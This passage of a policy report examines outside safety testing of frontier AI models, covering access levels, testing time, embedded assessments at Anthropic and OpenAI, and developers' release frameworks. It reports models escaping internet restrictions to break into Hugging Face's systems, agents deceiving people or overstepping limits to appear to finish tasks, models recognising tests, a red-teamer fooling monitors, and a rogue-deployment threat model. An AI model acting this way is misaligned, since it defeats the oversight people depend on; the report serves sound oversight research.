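| Model | Black-box: checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | Grey-box: fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, filter responses | White-box: activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal, full access to filters |
| Training data | Excluded topics and sources, risky topics included | Same as AL1 | Detailed contents and how the developer selected them |
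| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards, design and performance of filters | Same as AL1 | Exact filter settings, safety training data, rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Possible use | Minor update or low-risk model | Large jump in ability | Large jump in ability, with release depending on the result |

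Charnock and colleagues based the levels on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code does not define that term, but it mentions best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods, and they match one level to each. This matching is their own interpretation, based on public information, so developers may have given some evaluators more access than they assumed.

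They think developers could offer AL2 today, which is plausible because developers have already offered most of its parts separately. OpenAI has provided fine-tuning and log-probabilities for some models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have shown UK AISI and US CAISI how some of their filters work. AL3 is more of a proposal, since no developer appeared to have shared more about its training data than AL1 requires.

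A single label can leave out a lot, however. An evaluator might have grey-box access, a one-page summary of the training data and four days to work. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will mix levels, so reporting each row of the table separately would be more informative than calling a test "AL2".

### Leaks, theft and staff time

Developers have good reasons to worry about deeper access. Log-probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design, such as the size of its internal layers. Activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights. An evaluator could misuse a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack, or accidentally leak notes on how to get past the filters. Evaluators who assess several companies may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

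Evaluators are also targets of cyberattacks. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to get internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

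Most of the proposed remedies come from industries that already give auditors access. Evaluators can use even some white-box tools through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can give them temporary accounts, restrict each person to what the job requires and log every action. It can keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room on its premises. Nondisclosure agreements cover some of the remaining risks. Researchers are also developing secure enclaves, protected computing environments in which an evaluator could run a test without either side revealing its secrets, but these are still too slow and awkward to use reliably at the scale of a frontier model.

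These measures protect files and weights better than they protect ideas. A company can close an evaluator's account, but an evaluator who has learned how the company trains its models will take that knowledge to their next job. Vetting and a waiting period before joining a competitor help, though neither removes the problem.

Outside testing also takes up the developer's staff time, because someone has to set up access, answer questions and watch for misuse. Standard terms would save negotiating each arrangement from scratch, and a single contact person could coordinate the remaining work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the extra work, partly because companies already invite assessments that no law requires. That is a weak argument for deeper access, because a company may be happy to let outsiders send prompts and still have good reasons not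 to show them its training data.

### How long evaluators have had

Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and test methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, says 20 business days are often necessary for substantially new systems. Published tests have usually been shorter.

The figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who collected them from system cards and evaluators' reports with the help of Claude Opus 4.6. The author spot-checked the results and advises anyone who needs verified figures to consult the originals. The last column converts the times to working days, assuming testers took weekends off.

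| Model and release | Evaluator | Reported time | Working days, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | At most 5 |
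| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |

GPT-5 came closest to the standard. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before the release, but METR's evaluation took three weeks, and it is unclear whether it kept access until the release. Many developers have not published how long outside evaluators had, so the releases in the table may not be typical. The table also shows no clear trend, because the evaluators differ and some had tests ready while others had to build them.

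Three working days is still very short. For Opus 4.6, UK AISI had time before release to run its quick automated tests, but not to do the manual work that should follow a worrying result. US CAISI had one week to test the same model.

With more time, evaluators can repair broken tasks, improve the harness and repeat tests that gave odd results. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or adapt old ones, and tend to find only obvious problems. But longer testing may delay the release, and the developer may keep changing the model during the tests. Evaluators who start 20 business days before release could finish a careful study of a version that is never released. They can reduce this problem by developing their tests on an early checkpoint and repeating the most important ones on the final version, if the developer gives them access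 to both.

Apollo Research had little time to test Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than these dates suggest. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. This was sensible, because a model that recognises a hurried test for scheming may pass it whether or not it schemes. The lack of an assessment was neither a pass nor a fail, although someone who saw Apollo's name in the system card might have taken it for a pass.

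### Looking at the company as well as the model

Even a month with the finished model would be too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A developer's staff may use a model long before its release, when it could already do damage. The danger also depends on the controls around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. Finally, the model may recognise that it is being tested in the last checks before release.

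Apollo's main example is from 2026, when OpenAI models got around restrictions on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The example shows that outside evaluators need to start sooner, but it does not by itself show that they need to work inside the developer, since OpenAI could have sent them an earlier checkpoint. A better reason to work inside is to test the company's controls, such as monitoring, which an evaluator cannot do through an API that gives access only to the model.

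METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the results of a broader approach, which METR tried with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what could be made public, and then wrote a joint report. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

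The report is about one danger, a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run on their own inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR considered whether agents had the means to start one, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the company's safeguards.

METR assessed the means using four of its own benchmarks, two others and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided it was easy to check that the work was correct. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

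To assess agents' motives, METR relied mostly on real incidents, including some that companies had reported privately, and on cheating in its own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of bad behaviour, but varied in quality and could fail if disabled or fooled.

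METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this conclusion to become less reassuring within months.

The report's main strength is the breadth of its evidence. A test of one model could have shown what the model could do, but not whether anyone at the company would have noticed it doing so. METR said its access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. However, much of the evidence about monitoring came from the companies. Participants could also withdraw without the public finding out, so readers cannot tell whether another company took part and left.

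### The follow-up at Anthropic

METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026. It lists a second exercise from August to October, but the dates match a narrower study, at Anthropic alone, of how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. No second report on all four companies had appeared by early December.

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared data on its training methods, the computing power it used for each, the scores of its internal models and its forecasts for a future one. Someone who could only query a model would have access to few of these figures.

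METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. In September, Anthropic had said in its system card for Opus 5.5 that it did not find a sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. METR was clearly less confident than Anthropic that the company was below that threshold, though METR's range is wide enough that the two findings do not flatly contradict each other.

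Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show the effect of access most clearly. METR reviewed the section on automated research as part of the long study, using a private version of the report and extensive internal data. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal risk report to work from for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether Anthropic's reasoning was coherent, but could not check it against the company's data.

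Readers cannot fully check the conclusions METR drew from its greater access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its overall conclusions about risk, and it listed in general terms what was missing. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, which is uncertain because METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

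### Assessments from inside the developer

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by AI governance researchers at GovAI, describes two early embedded assessments.

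The first exercise took place at Anthropic in March 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) identifies the evaluator as David Rein of METR. Rein spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. He had access to internal systems and played a misbehaving agent trying to avoid detection. He found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic then fixed. METR (2026) judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on sabotage risk.

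Rein disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. But a real agent would have had to plan in its chain of thought, where the monitors could read it. METR believes monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they could have read the notes and brainstorming behind the attacks. The weaknesses were therefore harder for a model of that time to exploit than for a person.

In this pilot, one evaluator looked at a subset of the monitoring. Anthropic received the full 26-page report. Only some of METR's staff saw a redacted version, so few people there could review the work in detail.

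The second assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in. In July and August 2026, staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They could not query the model involved, which even an ordinary black-box tester can do, or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was also far more material than they could read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

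Charnock, Williams and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle. The table gives the main options and the researchers' recommendations.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, model alignment | All three at first, other areas later |
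| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, on a par with employees who do similar work |
| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events, unannounced | Ongoing, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agreed in advance |
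| What becomes public? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody formally, a senior employee, the board or similar body, the government | A senior employee, then the board, and the government if both fail |

The second recommendation would change access the most. Evaluators could ask for anything relevant, and a developer that refused would have to tell them why. In most earlier tests, the developer decided beforehand what to provide, so evaluators could not easily pursue something unexpected. Continuous presence also lets evaluators return to a weakness and check whether the developer has fixed it.

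The same freedom makes embedded work riskier for the developer. Evaluators in its offices may come across trade secrets unrelated to their task, or evidence of wrongdoing that creates legal trouble. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest supervising visitors, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take off site. Some of these precautions can make the visit less useful, because an evaluator who can go only where the company expects problems is less likely to find one it has overlooked.

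### What Amodei and Altman promised, and what has begun

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). They would verify that the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-level access. The heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support but did not make the same commitment.

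Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a METR team. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI announced a more limited programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Four organisations will each examine a particular subject:

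- Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will look at whether models try to undermine the company's control, in training, in tests or in internal use, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped".
- METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results). It can sample checkpoints from the run, records of what the model did, and alerts from the monitoring. A second METR study, of the monitoring itself, has preliminary agreement.
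- Transluce, which builds tools for studying AI behaviour, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives deception, manipulation and reward hacking as examples of what those tests should capture.
- Goodfire will carry out the work on model internals described earlier.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the programme fell short of the pledge. OpenAI says assessors will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. This could still be a great deal of access. For example, METR will set its own priorities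 within the chosen training run, and no earlier pre-release test had given METR records from inside a run of that size. But these evaluators may have to ask before following a problem from one project into another, which an employee can usually do freely.

As of early December 2026, employee-like access has begun at Anthropic, and Amodei has promised that it will be ongoing. It is too early to tell whether it will be continuous, and the findings METR published in November came from a study it started in August, before the promise. OpenAI has agreed to pilots on set subjects, at least two of them with a fixed length, but has no continuous arrangement yet. Gyges doubts that even Anthropic's version will achieve much, partly because METR has too few staff. Six people cannot follow everything that happens at a frontier developer, so a great deal will depend on whether they can choose what to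 examine.

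## How test results enter the release decision

Each developer decides whether to release its model, and outside evaluators' results are one part of the evidence. The developer sets the rules for how much those results count in its published safety framework. This policy also covers which dangerous abilities the developer looks for, when it tests for them, what it does if it finds them and who decides. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most frameworks include conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and some internal and external oversight.

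### From training to staff use to release

Checks before public release can come too late, because a developer's staff may already have used the model for months. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that such checks do not catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use, when it might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company.

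OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI tightened its requirements after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

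| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | No internet connection, monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily OpenAI can monitor the model |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for ordinary work | Alignment, filters, monitoring | More alignment and safety tests, simulated attacks, a look back at monitoring alerts, outside tests for the most capable models |
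| External deployment | The public | Alignment, filters, investigation of suspicious accounts | None, since this is the last stage |

When a model moves from research to staff use, it gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk, but 日本時事新聞 mentions outside tests only at the next step, before public release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at any stage but does not have to. The embedded assessments that OpenAI began in November could give outsiders an earlier view, but they cover set subjects and are not a condition for moving a model forward.

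### OpenAI's thresholds and who signs off

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of ability. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Ability | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
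| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

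Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks it has set in advance. Its staff write up the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies and outside evaluations. A good share of the outside testing therefore depends on this internal group asking for more evidence.

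If the model has crossed the High threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how someone could cause severe harm with the model, which safeguards are meant to prevent this and how well they work. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's recommendation. Any employee can ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation, and can report a suspected breach of the framework.

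The quality of these assessments depends on the staff who do them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development as well as before release. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified these safeguards, and its framework required it to halt further development until it had. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold.

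OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes preliminary evidence from August 2026 that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was over the threshold. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, objected that the company was improvising safeguards it should have had ready. The criticism is fair, but the threshold did have an effect, because OpenAI slowed down and added protections before it was certain that Astra had crossed it.

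The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and still protect its model better than the competitor did.

### Anthropic's risk reports

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has four thresholds. Two are about helping people make known or new chemical and biological weapons. The third is about models that have enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage. A model crosses the fourth if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

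Anthropic assesses its models together in a Risk Report every three to six months, so it does not necessarily publish a new report with each release. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it determines that a model used only by its staff poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it then has 30 days to publish an analysis. This is better than waiting for the public release, but staff could have used the model for a month or more before the analysis is published.

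Anthropic's own experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report too.

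At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. This gives employees a useful way to object, because those who know the systems may notice omissions that outsiders would miss.

Crossing a threshold does not automatically stop a release. For a model that could help create new weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses against known weapons, applied to more kinds of requests. It recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry but does not promise to meet it unilaterally. Under that standard, a developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to steal the model or reliably bypass its safeguards.

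Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful set the pace. The employee who led the rewriting acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the company had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Anthropic still promises to delay as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. These conditions are unlikely to be met often because several developers are so close in capability.

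### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it runs early warning tests with alert thresholds below these levels, which gives it time to prepare before a model reaches one. A model that has reached a level for misuse needs a safety case before general release. For levels concerning automated AI research, Google DeepMind also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use. Company staff prepare the safety case, and internal governance bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council, review it. Outside evaluators can contribute evidence but have no vote.

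### What the hedges on outside testing allow

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to working with outside testers only if it judges that a release "warrants deeper testing" and such testing is "available and feasible". It will have outsiders test its safeguards if "high quality third-party testing is available". Its Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to get independent expert opinion.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written in 2026 to meet its legal obligations, commits it to even less on this point, saying only that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". OpenAI will justify accepting a model's risks using advice from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts "as available and appropriate". Not For Private Gain considers this a retreat from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says that both documents apply and that it will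 keep using the older one where its practices go beyond what the law requires. Even so, a company could more easily defend skipping an outside test under the newer wording.

Anthropic's Risk Reports include tests by outside parties "as appropriate". External review of the report itself is compulsory in two situations. The first is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, a power Anthropic gave the Trust in April 2026. The second is when the report covers a "highly capable" model (one over the threshold for automated AI research) and the public version leaves out too much for readers to meaningfully judge its conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the "highly capable" threshold "a very high bar".

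Anthropic also decides whether a model has met it. METR's view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for automated research did not by itself oblige the company to act. Another weakness is that reviewers receive the report after the chief executive has approved it. They get it within a week of the board and the Trust, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier and may eventually require this.

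Some flexibility is reasonable because few organisations can test a frontier model well, and a strict rule could delay a harmless update when every suitable evaluator is busy. But a developer can make an outside test infeasible by asking for it a week before launch. A better rule would require a developer that releases a model without an outside test to say so publicly, and to disclose which evaluators it asked and how much time it offered them.

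Both companies have used outside evaluators more than their policies require. OpenAI has brought them in for many releases, and Anthropic has had METR review parts of two risk reports. The hedges in those policies matter most if a company becomes less willing to do this, perhaps because a competitor is about to release a better model.

### How a safety case differs from a passed test

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence such as test results, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that the argument applies to a given context. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* recommends borrowing the method from aviation and nuclear power.

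Suppose a developer wants its staff to use a new model that can edit the company's source code. It might argue that the model is unlikely to sabotage the code because monitors would catch an attempt in time. It then needs evidence that the monitors detect sabotage and cover every route by which the model can change code, and that somebody responds to their alerts quickly enough. The argument fails if the model has an unmonitored tool, even if the monitors passed every test.

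A model can also do badly on a danger check and still have a sound safety case. For example, a test might show that the model can find serious security flaws, and the developer could argue that releasing it only to a small group of vetted defenders is safe. That argument would no longer work if the developer released the model to everyone, even though its test scores would be the same.

OpenAI wants to use the method during training too. Its September 2026 paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

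A safety case mainly helps outside evaluators by showing them which assumptions the conclusion depends on, so they can challenge the weakest. The danger is that a developer who wants to release a model will find it easy to write a persuasive one. METR's rejection of Anthropic's February argument about automated research suggests that outsiders can catch a weak argument if they see enough of the evidence. A safety case also can't remove uncertainty that is already in the tests, so even a well-structured one couldn't turn METR's three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol into a precise measurement.

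### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

One body at OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, can stop a release over management's objections. It belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which kept certain powers when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee oversees safety in how the company develops and deploys models. It can also require other measures to reduce risk. When directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' gains.

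The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's questions or requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

This is good evidence that the committee does more than receive reports. But the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why, or whether an outside evaluator's finding played any part. Management may have accepted the committee's requests because it respects the committee's judgement, or because the delays were too minor to contest. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether management would accept a long delay that threatened a major launch.

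The committee's independence is also limited. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff to oversee the company. Without such staff, it has to rely largely on management to tell it what has gone wrong. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier containment failures before the Hugging Face break-in.

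### Advice, a written answer or a veto

Most outside findings are advice, and the developer decides whether and how to act on them. This suits a young science, because evaluators can report a suspicion without having to prove it, and developers have less reason to fear giving them access. But a developer can also ignore an inconvenient finding, and outsiders may never learn that it did.

A duty to answer in writing would make that harder. Before release, the developer would have to say whether it accepted each finding, what it had changed, and why it had rejected any findings. OpenAI voluntarily did something close to this for gpt-oss by recording which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted. Anthropic asks its external reviewers for a public report, but its policy does not commit it to answering the reviewers. None of the three frameworks contains a general duty to answer findings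 in writing.

Such a duty would require little beyond staff time, and the developer would still make the release decision. It would also leave a record, so if a model later caused harm that an evaluator had warned about, the board and the public could see what the company had known and how it had justified the release. The developer might still give a boilerplate answer. Some answers would have to stay private because they would reveal how to get past a safeguard, but the board could see those in full.

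An evaluator with a binding veto could block a release. None of the three frameworks gives an outside evaluator that power. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has it, but the committee consists of OpenAI's own directors. The argument for a veto is that it works even when the developer is determined to go ahead, which is when an outside check matters most. Anthropic accepts something like this in principle. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers, though it has not given anyone such power over itself.

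There are good reasons to be cautious about giving outside evaluators a veto over release. A false alarm could hold back a useful model for months, and test results are often too uncertain to support a yes-or-no decision. Developers that could choose who held the veto would look for lenient evaluators, and those that could not choose might share as little as possible. If only one company faced a veto, it could also lose its market to a less careful rival.

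A narrower veto would avoid some of these problems by letting an evaluator block a release only if the developer had failed to provide the final model, the agreed testing time or an answer to a serious finding. It is much easier to establish whether evaluators received a checkpoint than whether a model could help start a pandemic. For now, combining a duty to answer with this procedural veto seems better than giving evaluators a general power to stop releases.

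### An illustrative release calendar

Whatever power evaluators have, they need to report while the developer can still change something. The hypothetical calendar below counts back in business days from a launch on day 0 and allows outside testers the 20 business days that the EU code treats as appropriate for most tests.

| Business days before launch | Length | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 42 to 23 | 20 days | Outside evaluators test a first checkpoint, then a second one that arrives on day 32 |
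| 22 to 20 | 3 days | Evaluators write up their findings, and the developer checks them for factual errors |
| 19 to 10 | 10 days | The developer fixes problems and produces the version it intends to release |
| 9 to 5 | 5 days | Evaluators retest that version |
| 4 to 2 | 3 days | The developer answers the findings in writing and decides whether to release |
| 1 | 1 day | The developer completes the system card |

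The process takes a little over eight weeks, but it need not delay the launch by the full eight weeks because much of it can overlap with the developer's own tests and with internal deployment. The second checkpoint lets evaluators see whether the model is changing in a worrying direction, and they can reuse the tests they prepared for the first. If the evaluators find nothing that needs fixing, the developer may be able to launch up to two weeks early.

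Now suppose the developer decides during the retest that the model should be better at programming. It trains the model further and delivers a new version on day 3. The five days of retesting were spent on a model that nobody will use. A new retest, the decision and the system card take nine business days, so the launch slips by six. If the developer keeps the launch date, it releases a version that outsiders have not tested, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023.

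A late correction to the user interface should not restart testing, but further training can change abilities that seem unrelated to its purpose. A sensible compromise is to freeze the model before the retest, allow exceptions only for urgent safety fixes, and follow each fix with a shorter test of whatever it might have affected.

A fixed launch date causes a different problem, because a delay in training can leave less time for testing and fixes. Suppose the developer has announced the date and training runs three weeks late, so evaluators get the first checkpoint 27 days before launch instead of 42. If they still take 20 days, the seven that remain are just enough for the write-up, the decision and the system card. The developer would have no time to fix any problem they found or retest the model. To make time for both, it would have to cut the first round of testing to five days, about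 as long as METR had with GPT-4.5.

Neither choice is good, and everyone is under pressure to call the remaining problems acceptable. The developer could avoid this by announcing a date only after the retest. If it has to announce one earlier for commercial reasons, it should at least decide beforehand which findings would make it postpone the release.

### Which updates need a full check

Developers update their models constantly, so an eight-week check of every small change would be impractical. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI checks every frontier model it plans to release, and any agent that is a substantial advance, even if only its own staff will use it. It rechecks an existing model if the conditions of its release change so much that the old reports no longer apply, for instance because customers can now fine-tune it. Smaller updates need a check if they bring an unexpectedly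 large increase in ability.

The last rule has a gap, because a developer cannot know that an update has unexpectedly improved a dangerous ability unless it tests for that ability. OpenAI says in its newer framework that it may run "lighter-touch" tests when it updates a model. It would be safer to run quick automated tests on every update that involves further training, and use the results to decide whether to run a full check.

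Small improvements also add up. Suppose a developer does a full check only when an update raises the success rate on a hacking test by at least ten percentage points. Four updates of three points each would add twelve points without triggering a full check. To prevent this, the developer should compare each update with the last model that went through a full check rather than with the previous release.

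A full check also makes sense when the model has not changed but people can do more with it. Connecting it to laboratory equipment, letting it run for days instead of minutes, or removing a filter could make the old result irrelevant. If only one safeguard has changed, outside evaluators can test that safeguard without measuring all the model's abilities again.

Releasing a model's weights calls for the strictest check. With a model behind an API, a developer can monitor users, close accounts, repair filters and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. None of this works on a downloaded copy. The Preparedness Framework therefore suggests fine-tuning the model in danger checks if OpenAI intends to release the weights, as it did with gpt-oss.

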